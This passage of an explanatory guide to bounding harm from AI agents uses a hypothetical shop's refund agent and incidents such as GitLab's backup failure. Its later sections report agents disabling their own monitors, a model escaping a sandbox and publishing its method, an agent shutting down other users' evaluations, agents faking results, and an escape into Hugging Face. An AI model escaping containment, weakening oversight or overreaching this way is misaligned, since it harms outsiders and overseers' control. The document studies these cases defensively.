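Sources disagree about how long the scrubber had been off. Broughton gives three weeks. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a campaigners' page, quotes the American parent company's own report, which says staff put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, almost six weeks before the leak. Either way, a weekly check would have found it off several times.

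People at the plant had taken the equipment out of use on purpose, so these were not hidden failures in the strict sense. Each outage had its own reason, but nobody seems to have acted on their combined effect. HSE observes that the flare was critical to the plant's protection and that this had gone unrecognised. An agent's owner should therefore keep one list of every safeguard that is currently off. It may be reasonable to switch off the payout delay for a day or to pause the alarms during an upgrade, but the two should not happen on the same day.

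The quoted company report also says that the scrubber went on standby after the plant had stopped producing the chemical, with 183,000 pounds (83 tonnes) still in storage. The danger came from the stored liquid, so stopping production did not remove it. The equivalent mistake with an agent is to switch off monitoring when a project ends, while the agent's credentials still work.

It is hard to tell how many lives working equipment would have saved. The National Research Council concludes that the equipment failures made the disaster more severe, but says only that the scrubber could neutralise some of the gas. The chemical solution inside the scrubber was warm the next morning, so it may have neutralised a little gas even while the scrubber was off. Refrigeration might have helped most, because the contents of a cold tank would have reacted more slowly and given people time to respond.

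Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, explain how a series of sensible-looking changes could have brought water near the tank at all:

1. The builders used ordinary steel for the vent pipes instead of stainless steel. A constant flow of nitrogen was supposed to keep out damp air and prevent rust.
2. The pumps that moved the chemical proved unreliable, so staff pushed it out with nitrogen pressure instead. This meant closing a valve, which interrupted the flow through the vent pipes.
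3. The pipes rusted, and the rust caused the chemical to form a solid that clogged them.
4. Staff began to flush the pipes with water, which reacts violently with the chemical.

The people who changed the pumping method probably did not know that the pipes relied on the nitrogen. Bloch and Vaughen think it likely that flushing a clogged valve set off the disaster. The exact route of the water remains uncertain. Union Carbide blames sabotage, but Broughton says numerous independent sources have challenged that theory.

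An agent's safeguards can depend on each other in ways nobody has written down. The shop's 54-minute payout delay is long enough only because somebody can stop the agent within that time. If the shop later cuts its evening staff, the delay may become too short even though nobody changed it. Recording what each safeguard relies on gives whoever changes the staffing a chance to notice the problem.

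### GitLab's unusable backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their projects. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers meant to empty a faulty standby database but ran the command on the live one instead. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what staff found when they looked for a copy of the data.

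| Copy | What staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to online storage | Nothing there |
| Snapshots of whole disks | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Standby database | Already emptied during the attempted repair |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for the test system | Usable, and about six hours old |

The daily export had failed because the export program was an older version than the database. The system sent an e-mail about each failure, but the receiving server rejected the messages because they lacked a required form of authentication. Staff saw no failure notices, so they assumed the backups were fine.

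GitLab had left the disk snapshots off because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient. If a team neglects each backup because it has the others, several backups can give less protection than one that somebody checks.

GitLab recovered from the extra snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for an unrelated test that afternoon. It still lost about six hours of changes, which affected at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system had slow, cheap disks. A practice restore would have revealed the missing export and how long recovery from those disks would take.

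The snapshots that worked were the ones GitLab used routinely. Staff loaded them into the test system every day, so they would have noticed a failure. An owner can do the same by using backups for a second, routine purpose. If the shop's weekly sales report runs on a restored copy of the database, a failed restore means a missing report, which somebody will notice.

GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody had been responsible for doing so. Its planned improvements included assigning an owner for data durability, testing restores automatically, and making it more obvious which machine an engineer was working on. It chose not to rely on banning dangerous commands, since a ban would prevent only one of the many ways to lose data.

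### Worn roads and worn barriers

These three cases became known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how much harm decay causes in general. Statistics on road maintenance cover far more cases and show a more complicated relationship between decay and harm.

In *Where the Rubber Meets the Road* (2021; published in an economics journal in 2025), Bock, Cardazzi and Humphreys studied the effects of road damage in California. Because damaged roads may differ from smooth ones in other ways, such as traffic, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in damage that come from an outside source. They found that damage raises crash rates and lowers average speeds, both by enough to matter economically.

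The two effects influence severity in opposite ways. Suppose damage caused 10 per cent more crashes but slowed traffic by 5 per cent. The average crash would involve about 10 per cent less energy, and the number of deaths might rise or fall.

Levinson, Yokoo and Marasteanu (2019), in *Pavement Condition and Crashes*, compared road quality with crashes on Minnesota highways over 12 years. Roads with poor surfaces had more injuries and property damage. On curves, however, smoother roads had more crashes of every kind, including fatal ones. The researchers suggest that a rough curve may keep drivers alert. In snow, smoother roads had fewer fatal crashes.

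This study is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Californian one. It measures only associations, and several of its explanatory variables describe the crashes themselves, such as whether they happened at a weekend. The result for curves could come from the model's design, but it fits the finding that people slow down on bad roads.

A worn road surface mostly makes drivers more likely to lose control, whereas a decayed guard rail leaves them less protected when they do. Neither study measured the effect of decayed guard rails, but there is good reason to expect it to be worse, because drivers can feel a rough surface and slow down but don't drive more carefully past a rail with rusted bolts. Pilots landing at Muan likewise could not allow for the concrete inside the mound.

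The same distinction applies to an agent. If its order-lookup tool becomes slow and returns incomplete records, the agent will make more mistakes, but staff will see them and complain. If the payout delay stops working, refunds arrive sooner and customers are pleased. An owner who waits for complaints will repair the lookup tool and leave the delay broken.

### How long a hidden failure lasts

An owner can estimate how often a safeguard will be down when it is needed. Let λ be its failure rate (the average number of breakdowns per year) and *T* the time between tests in years. Assume that each test finds any fault and that somebody repairs it at once.

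Just after a test, the safeguard certainly works. After a time *t*, the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λ*t* while that number is small. The chance therefore climbs from zero to about λ*T* just before the next test, and its average over the whole period is about half of that:

Average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

The approximation is good when λ*T* is well below 1. The exact formula is:

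Average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Suppose the shop's payout delay silently breaks once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5. With yearly tests, λ*T* is also 0.5. The approximation gives 25 per cent and the exact formula 21 per cent. With monthly tests, both give about 2 per cent.

A runaway agent costs the shop €400 if the delay works and €4,000 if it is broken. The expected loss is therefore €400 plus €3,600 times the probability that the delay is broken.

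| Time between tests | Share of time the delay is broken | Expected loss per runaway |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | €1,170 |
| Three months | 6% | €620 |
| One month | 2% | €470 |
| One week | 0.5% | €420 |

If nobody tests the delay, the chance that it has broken is 63 per cent after two years and 92 per cent after five.

The shop can also use the table to decide how often to test. If the agent ran away once a year, monthly tests would save about €690 a year compared with a yearly test, or €63 for each of the 11 extra tests. Weekly tests would save only another €57 for 40 more tests, or about €1.40 each. That is too little to justify an employee's time, but it may justify having a program run the tests.

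A second safeguard helps more if it is tested at a different time from the first. Suppose the shop adds another control with the same failure rate that would also keep the loss to €400, and tests each control once a year. If it tests them on the same day, both will be broken 5.8 per cent of the time. This is higher than the 4.5 per cent obtained by multiplying 21 per cent by 21 per cent, because both controls are most likely to be broken just before the annual test. Testing them six months apart reduces the figure to 3.9 per cent at no extra cost.

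### Where the formula is too optimistic

All these figures assume that the failures are independent. At GitLab they were not, because the attempt to repair the standby database destroyed the live one. Similarly, a single software update could both disable the payout delay and trigger the faulty refunds. The delay would then be broken just when the shop needed it, however low its average unavailability. The shop should therefore test its safeguards after every change to the agent or the payment software, in addition to the regular tests.

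A test may also miss some faults. For example, a test that only checks whether the delay program is running would miss a fault that lets large refunds skip the queue. If the monthly test misses a fifth of the ways the delay can break, those faults build up unnoticed. After two years, the chance that one is present is 18 per cent, just below the figure for a full test once a year. The best test imitates the real event as closely as possible.

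The failure rate is usually a guess. If the shop tests the delay every month for a year and always finds it working, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three failures a year, because a delay with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It would also be broken 12 per cent of the time, even with monthly tests. A new safeguard therefore needs more frequent tests than one with years of results.

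Owners can rely less on tests if they make failures visible. The shop could set its payment program to require a release code from the delay program for every refund. If the delay broke, all refunds would stop, and customers would complain within a day or two. An obvious nuisance like this is usually better than a hidden risk of losing thousands of euros, provided that somebody repairs the fault quickly, which nobody did with the red signal at Larissa.

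### How an agent's safeguards wear out

Software does not rust, but its surroundings keep changing, and people keep making exceptions.

An agent's permissions tend to grow over time, which is called permission creep. A customer or an employee complains the same day if the agent lacks a right it needs, but nobody complains if it keeps one it no longer needs. Suppose the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses during the December rush. In January the agent works well, so nobody has a reason to think about the extra right, and it stays. After several such episodes, the agent may be able to do much of what the shop once took care to prevent. The simplest remedy is to give every new right an expiry date, as with a temporarily raised cap.

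An allowlist can become outdated because what the agent can reach at an approved address may change. A supplier might add file uploads to a site that the agent's owner approved only for downloads. A company might close and let its web address lapse, and a stranger could then buy the address and receive whatever the agent sends there. The owner should remove entries that the agent has not used for some months and recheck what the agent can do at the remaining addresses.

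Alarms lose their value when most of them are false. If one goes off falsely 20 times a week and once a year for a real fault, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, and no reasonable employee will treat each as an emergency. Telling staff to pay more attention will not help for long. The owner has to fix the cause of the false alarms or raise the threshold, and accept that with a higher threshold some faults will be detected later.

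An alarm can also fail silently, as GitLab's did. It is safer for the backup program to report every success to a separate system, which raises an alarm if no report arrives by a set time. A broken backup, a broken e-mail system and a crashed server would then all trigger the alarm. The separate system needs occasional testing, because it can fail silently too.

The agent may itself weaken a safeguard. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them while carrying out routine instructions. An agent asked to free up disk space may delete its own logs, and one asked to reduce false alarms may switch off an alarm that detects real problems.

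The unavailability formula assumes that safeguards break at random times, so it does not apply when an agent disables one. An agent that disables an alarm during a task may do damage minutes later in the same task, weeks before the next test. The agent's credentials should therefore not let it change its own limits, logs or alarms. If it has to work on such systems, a person should approve each change, and a program that the agent cannot access should compare the settings with an approved copy every few minutes.

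### A testing schedule with named owners

The shop could use a schedule like this one. In practice, the last column should give a person's name, not only a job title.

| Safeguard | Test | How often | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout delay | Refund €1 to the shop's own account; check that it waits and that staff can cancel it | Monthly | Payments manager |
| Refund cap | Request 25 one-cent refunds in under a minute; check that the last few fail | Monthly | Payments manager |
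| Alarms and logs | Try a forbidden action from the agent's account; check that the log records it and that someone receives the alarm | Weekly, by program | Systems administrator |
| Backups | Restore the latest copy on a separate machine, count the orders and time the work | Monthly | Systems administrator |
| Stop switch | Hold an unannounced drill and time it from first sign to full stop | Every three months | Shift manager |
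| Permissions and allowlist | Search for credentials from the agent's account; remove unused rights and addresses | Every three months | Shop owner |
| Customer warnings | Log in to the spare e-mail account and open the contact list | Every six months | Customer service manager |

The drill measures how long staff take to stop the agent, which is the number the other figures depend on most. If staff need much longer than the hour assumed so far, the shop should lengthen the delay or improve its alarms. Staff who know that a drill is coming will be faster than usual, so an announced drill gives a best case. Some drills should also take place at night or on a weekend, when fewer people are around.

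A restore test should end with somebody using the restored data. A program can confirm that a file exists and opens, but an employee who looks up yesterday's orders will also notice if half of them are missing. The test machine must not be able to send e-mail or payments, or the restored copy might contact customers a second time. GitLab took a similar precaution by removing from its test copies the settings for sending automatic messages to other systems.

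A test can leave a safeguard switched off, which is the kind of failure testing is meant to prevent. For example, an employee might switch off the payout delay to test something else and forget to switch it back on. Every test should therefore end with a check that any safeguard switched off for it is on again.

Naming an owner achieves little if that person has no time for the work. OSE had a rule that someone should check the recordings for routes set by hand, but it lacked the staff, and the recordings were hard to retrieve. The shop should set aside paid hours for the tests and name a deputy for each owner. A program should remind both when a test is overdue, so that someone still gets the reminder if one of them has left.

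The owner of a safeguard also needs authority to act when a test fails. If the payout delay is broken, the payments manager could cut the refund cap from 100 an hour to 10 until somebody repairs the delay. If the agent were stopped after an hour, the worst loss would be 10 × 1 × €40 × 1 = €400, the same as with a working delay. Ten refunds an hour is the shop's average, so customers would have to wait at busy times. The repair should have a deadline, after which the agent stops paying refunds, so that the shop doesn't get used to working without the delay.

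## Deciding whether to deploy when harm cannot be bounded

As long as its payout delay works, the shop can limit the loss from a runaway agent to €400, because the only harm is lost money and all of that money passes through a system the shop controls. Some harms don't pass through any system the owner controls. The owner can make these less likely but can't cap them, and so has to decide whether the agent should do the job at all.

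### Harms that no setting can cap

A disclosed secret does damage for as long as somebody can use it. The shop can cancel a leaked access key within minutes, but it cannot take back the leaked address of a customer who has moved to escape a violent partner. That one address could do more harm than 200,000 order numbers, so the number of records disclosed is a poor measure of the danger.

When an agent controls a machine, hardware such as the Therac-20's circuits can often limit physical injury, but it cannot when the agent only gives advice and a person acts on it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The danger was that patients would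 be treated too late. Restricting the tool's access could not reduce that danger, because the tool was not an agent and already had no way to touch a patient.

Persuasion is hard to limit because it works through text, which is what the owner wants the agent to produce. A rate limit caps the number of messages, but a single message can convince a customer to keep using a dangerous product. It can also convince an employee to approve something harmful, which weakens any safeguard that depends on a person, especially if the employee knows only what the agent has written. On a larger scale, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses election manipulation as one of its main examples. Voters may never learn what influenced them, and nobody can restore the opinions they held before.

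Harm to outsiders is difficult to limit because the owner does not control their systems. The shop can back up its own database but not a courier company's, and it can't set caps on the courier's systems or read their logs. The shop is also likely to underestimate the harm, because it can lose only what it has. If it is a company with €100,000 and its agent does €10 million of damage to other businesses, it bears at most a hundredth of the loss. An owner who counts only the shop's losses would accept risks that the other businesses would refuse.

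The problem is greatest where many people depend on one service. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than safeguards are developing. People who lose electricity because of a power company's agent had no say in the decision to deploy it.

Small harms can also add up across many deployments. Suppose 100,000 shops use the same model, and at each shop it wrongly denies €2 of compensation to 500 customers a year. The customers of any one shop lose €1,000 in total, which its owner will probably never notice, but the customers of all the shops lose €100 million. Only somebody able to compare many deployments, usually the model's developer, can detect this. A developer can limit the harm from a new fault by giving each new version to 1 per cent of its customers first, provided that it collects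 their complaints in one place before releasing the version more widely.

### Why a better-behaved model is not enough

If the environment cannot limit a harm, an operator can instead use a model that fails less often. Suppose the shop's agent runs out of control once a year, at a cost of €400. The shop switches to a model that fails a tenth as often and, because of its good record, considers letting the agent order stock as well, where a failure costs €40,000. The table gives the expected loss per year.

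| Model | Refunds only (€400 per failure) | Stock orders (€40,000 per failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, one failure a year | €400 | €40,000 |
| New model, one failure in ten years | €40 | €4,000 |

The new model fails a tenth as often as the old one in either job. But if the shop changes the job at the same time, so that each failure does 100 times as much damage, its expected loss rises from €400 to €4,000. Failures would have to become 100 times rarer to keep the loss at €400. This is risk compensation by the owner, like the higher speed limits on Sweden's rebuilt roads.

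The shop might still accept the higher figure. If automatic ordering saved €10,000 a year and the shop could survive a €40,000 loss, the change would pay for itself. The owner can't reason this way about a customer's injury or a disclosed address, because they have no figure for what either would cost.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model was the company's best-aligned so far by essentially every measure it had, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The system card compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because experienced guides are hired for harder climbs. Anthropic's staff gave the model more access than earlier ones and checked on it less often. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar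 evaluations belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions.

It is also very hard to prove that a model's failures are rare enough. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without failing, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about 3 million tasks in a row without a failure. At the shop's average of 10 refunds an hour, day and night, that would take 34 years.

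Tests are much faster to run, but they may not resemble real use. Anthropic's automated tests did not clearly show how serious Mythos Preview's reckless actions could be, because they could not imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which those actions occurred. Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first let its staff use the model.

### Can capable agents get past their boundaries?

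A boundary limits harm only if the agent cannot break it. Critics can therefore argue that containment works for weak agents, which would do little damage anyway, but fails for strong ones.

In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from its sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, gaining broad internet access on the way, and then, without being asked, published details of its method on obscure public websites. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This total combines quite different kinds of behaviour and omits the number of runs that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

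Other tests of Mythos Preview were more reassuring. Outside testers found that it could escape from a sandbox by exploiting known flaws or wrong settings, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date. It may be capable of more than these tests showed, because its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on text. Developers have since built stronger models.

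In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The incident shows that a leading developer can misjudge how well it has isolated its agents, and that an outsider may bear the harm. It is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attempt such a thing. According to *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to measure hacking ability. A refund agent has a different task and normally keeps those safeguards. The damage disclosed by late July was also limited. However, one expert Stokel-Walker interviewed considered the test normal and said that the models' capability had changed.

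Some limits weaken less than others as agents become more skilled. A sandbox tries to keep the agent away from something dangerous, whereas keeping little money in an account reduces how much the agent could take. If the shop keeps €5,000 in its refund account, has no overdraft and tops the account up by hand, even an agent that has escaped its sandbox can't take more than €5,000 from that account. It also can't leak dates of birth that the shop never collected. An owner who plans to install stronger models should rely on this kind of limit where possible.

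Such limits protect the shop but not outsiders, because an escaped agent with internet access could attack unrelated companies. Whether it tries depends on the model's behaviour. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the harm. Protecting strangers' computers requires a well-behaved model as well as containment, whereas preventing the agent from emptying the shop's account depends much less on how the model behaves.

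### Containment, behaviour or resilience

Anthropic argues for containing the agent first and shaping the model's behaviour second. A year before publishing this argument in May 2026, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By publication, such access was routine. Better training had made failures less likely, but the possible damage had grown with the access. Refusing to deploy also meant giving up more, because agents could now do work that once took a person or a whole team. Anthropic concluded that it had to cap the damage, and that a boundary does this best because it holds whether the user, the model or an attacker causes the failure.

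Anthropic's test results show why it does not trust the model alone. When attackers tried to trick Claude Opus 4.7 with planted instructions, single attempts succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt, they succeeded 5 to 6 per cent of the time. Boundaries also fail, as they did when files left through an address Anthropic had approved, but engineers can inspect and correct a boundary more easily than a model's tendencies.

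Emphasising model behaviour over environment design makes more sense where no boundary is available, and Anthropic accepts that the model then has to compensate. An agent that advises worried customers can do harm through the content of its answers, and only something that understands the content can prevent that. Even a well-contained agent needs good judgement to be useful, because a refund cap applies equally to justified and fraudulent refunds. This is a strong case for work on model behaviour, but it does not establish that a particular model behaves well enough for a particular job. That depends on how bad one failure would be.

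In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so one careful company can't protect the public from all the others. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

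The measures that paper proposes would help people avoid harm, defend against it and remedy it, which roughly matches Haddon's three phases. In an election, for instance, officials could publish polling times through a channel voters already know, monitor for false announcements, and extend voting hours if one kept people away. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable or resilient a society already is.

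Of these approaches, only resilience protects outsiders from an owner who takes no precautions. Its main drawback is that people who gain nothing from an agent may have to pay for defences against it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* observes that large companies can spend heavily on computer security, while important organisations with fewer resources will struggle to adopt new defences in time. The foundation plans to direct significant funding to these organisations. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that if AI incidents become a lasting problem, AI should be valued by the benefits that remain after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and their spread.

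Kapoor and colleagues wrote their article to launch a research organisation. It states their priorities and is not evidence that particular measures work. Resilience also takes years to build, so an owner deciding this week can count only on the defences that outsiders already have. A foundation's plan to help a small clinic with outdated software does not make the clinic safer now.

### Withholding a model

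In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it later described the model's blast radius as too high to ship. The main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Much of the danger therefore came from deliberate misuse, in addition to any mistakes the model might make by itself. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the decision.

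Anthropic gave organisations access to the model if they could use it to find and repair flaws. *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic urged even these users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. The programmer Simon Willison thought restricting access was a reasonable trade-off, because the risks were credible and it gave trusted teams time to prepare.

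About two months later, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an older, weaker model answers instead when a question touches certain dangerous topics, which happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A small group of defenders received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those restrictions removed. The April decision turned out to be a delay followed by a narrower release. It shows that a developer can hold back a valuable product. But Anthropic made the judgement itself, and its article on containment gives no figure for an acceptable blast radius, so other companies cannot apply the same standard.

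A model that the public can't use may still do harm inside the company that built it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

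The sources are anonymous and Mills gives few details of the tests, so the report is better evidence of how worried staff are than of what the models can do. The doubt about internal use has firmer support, because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model and Mythos Preview's most serious incidents happened before its limited release. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it and reduces the number of copies in use. But a developer's own agents often have more access than a customer's would, and they work near the systems used to build and monitor later models. A company that judges a model too dangerous to sell therefore has to decide separately what the model may do in-house.

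### A procedure for deciding

An owner can work through these steps for each task, starting from the inventory and assuming that the model will eventually fail.

1. **Deploy** if tested limits keep the worst plausible loss, including losses to outsiders, to an amount the owner could repay in full.
2. If they do not, **narrow the task** by removing the part that could cause unlimited harm, and return to step 1 with what remains.
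3. If the job needs that part, **keep a person in the loop**, provided that the person can recognise a bad action, has time to examine each one and can check the facts without relying on the agent.
4. If no such person is available, or if one missed error would be intolerable, **decline**.

Here is how the shop might decide on four proposed tasks.

| Task | Worst harm with current limits | Decision |
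|---|---|---|
| Pay routine refunds | €400 per runaway, or €4,000 if the payout delay is broken | Deploy |
| Answer questions about deliveries | One customer's address disclosed to another | Narrow: the agent sees the delivery status but not the address |
| Order new stock | €40,000 for one wrong order | Keep a person in the loop: a manager checks each order against sales records |
| Tell customers whether a recalled heater is safe to use | Fire or injury | Decline: the agent sends the manufacturer's notice unchanged, and staff answer questions |

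Human review suits stock orders because the shop places only a few a week and the manager can compare each with the sales figures. It would fail for hundreds of messages a day. Even with so few orders, the manager will miss some errors, so a spending limit is still worth having.

The heater question is different because a wrong answer could kill someone, and the shop cannot limit that harm once the customer has read the answer. A model that answered correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would still mislead one customer in a thousand. But staff make mistakes too, so the owner should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the job. If customers would otherwise get no warning, not deploying the agent could do more harm than deploying a cautious one. Here the manufacturer's notice is a better alternative because it already contains the correct advice.

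The comparison is harder when an agent offers something that people would otherwise go without, such as medical advice at night in a town with no doctor. Some patients would benefit and others might be harmed, and the harm may not show up in an average. The service's owner should first limit it, for example to recognising emergencies and calling an ambulance, and should tell patients what it cannot do. The owner should also ask independent clinicians to compare patients' outcomes with those from before the service began, because the owner has an interest in finding that it helps.

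An owner who decides not to give an agent a task should write down which condition the task failed. The shop might reconsider letting the agent place stock orders without a manager's approval if its suppliers allowed free cancellation within a week, since the worst loss would then be small. A new model with better test scores would not be enough reason to reconsider, because a wrong order would still cost €40,000.

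## Judging a deployment and assigning responsibility

The person who approves a deployment often didn't build it. At the shop, the approver might be an outside auditor or the owner's insurer, who can't just take the builders' word that the refund cap and the backups work. They can use the Haddon matrix as a checklist, looking in each of its nine cells for a safeguard and some proof that it works.

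### The shop's matrix, filled in

| Phase | Acts on | Safeguard | Evidence to ask for | Often empty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Model | Trial on old complaints before a new model goes live | Results for the version now in use, including its mistakes | No |
| Pre-event | Tools | Database tools that only fetch one order or add a note | A refused attempt to delete a test record from the agent's account | No |
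| Pre-event | Surrounding systems | Credentials limited to the job | A list of live credentials, exported from the systems that issued them | No |
| Event | Model | The agent stops when a complaint doesn't match the order | Results of tests with planted mismatches | Yes |
| Event | Tools | Cap of 100 refunds an hour | A log entry from a time when the cap refused a refund | No |
| Event | Surrounding systems | Stop switch that any employee on duty may press | The time staff took in the last unannounced drill | No |
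| Post-event | Model | The agent's own report of what it did | A sample of reports compared with the log | Yes |
| Post-event | Tools | Payout delay, during which staff can cancel refunds | The record of a cancelled test refund | Yes |
| Post-event | Surrounding systems | Backups that none of the agent's credentials can open | The log of the latest restore, with the number of orders and the time it took | Present but untested |

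The last column is a judgement, not a survey result. It is based on cases like GitLab's untested backups and the shortage of rollback functions that Ding and colleagues found.

An empty cell is sometimes acceptable. The shop could manage without the agent's own report because the log contains the same facts in a more reliable form. A deployment with safeguards only in the model column is much more worrying, because they all fail if the model does.

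A matrix can also have every cell filled and still leave a gap. Only the pre-event row, for example, offers much protection against the disclosure of an address, so the auditor should go through the matrix once for each line of the inventory.

### Telling a working safeguard from a paper one

A written policy shows only that somebody intended to have a cap, and a settings page shows that the cap existed on the day of the audit. A log entry in which the cap refused a real request shows that it worked at least once. If the cap has never refused a request, the agent may have behaved well, or the cap may be too high or not connected to anything, as Knight Capital's limit was. The auditor can find out by watching staff run the one-cent test.

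Records should come directly from the system that made them. If Crane had listed PocketOS's credentials from memory, he would have described the token that enabled the failure as one for web domains, whereas an export from Railway would have shown its real scope.

*Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, describes several bad habits to look for in how agents are given access. People lend agents their own logins, give them keys that never expire, grant broader access than the task needs, and run agents under an employee's account. When an agent uses an employee's login, no one can tell from the log whether the agent or the employee took an action.

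Limits on what an agent may disclose need a different test. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes one at the property company City Developments. Testers used seven accounts with different access rights to four areas of company data. They used the restricted accounts to ask indirectly, over several messages, about data those accounts were not allowed to see, then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. An auditor could write to the shop as one invented customer and try to learn about another's order.

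Human approval is the hardest safeguard to audit. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent rarely errs. Planting errors can show which. Suppose the shop adds 20 wrong refunds to the approval queue over a month, with payment blocked, and staff catch 12. That is 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

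### What governments ask for

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Both documents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its relevant duties cover only "high-risk" systems.

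| Subject | IMDA | Six agencies | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Minimum tools and data; a separate identity for each agent | Minimum privileges; never broad or unrestricted access | Protection against tampering, but no specific rule on permissions |
| Limits | Limits built into the system in preference to written instructions; a way to take the agent offline | Rate limits; isolation; the agent stops and asks when uncertain | Overseers can stop the system safely |
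| Reversibility | A person's approval before irreversible actions | Approval where errors are costly; a way to roll back | Overseers can override or reverse the output |
| Recovery | Fallback plans; logs that nobody can delete | Incident procedures, tested in advance | Providers report serious incidents; deployers suspend a system that poses a risk |
| Maintenance | Continuous testing; a review of each significant change | Regular security tests; a list of approved agents, compared with those running | Providers monitor systems after sale; deployers keep logs for at least six months |

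The European duties in the table do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses.

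A refund agent probably falls outside this group, though it could be included if the shop let it decide who may buy on credit. The Act's transparency rules also cover ordinary agents, and the law firm COBALT points out that these rules have been in force since 2 August 2026. They require whoever provides an agent that talks to the public to make sure people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. A shop that built its own agent has this duty.

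NIST has no column because its work on agents has produced few requirements so far. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly posed questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but in November the resulting demonstration project was still only planned. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists security controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposed topics. (An executive order of September 2026 made federal agencies replace "AI" with "SI", so anyone searching for these documents should try both.)

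### Which requirements an auditor can check

A requirement is checkable if two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Many official requirements are not checkable, or become so only with extra work by the owner.

| Requirement | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot write to its logs (six agencies) | Yes, by trying to change an entry from its account |
| Every agent appears in a central list (IMDA, six agencies) | Yes, by comparing the list with the agents running |
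| Deployers keep logs for six months (EU) | Yes, by asking for the oldest entry |
| Least privilege (IMDA, six agencies) | Only after the owner has written down what the job needs |
| Rate limits (six agencies) | Only that one exists, because the guidance gives no number |
| Use for low-risk tasks only (six agencies) | No, because the guidance sets no threshold |
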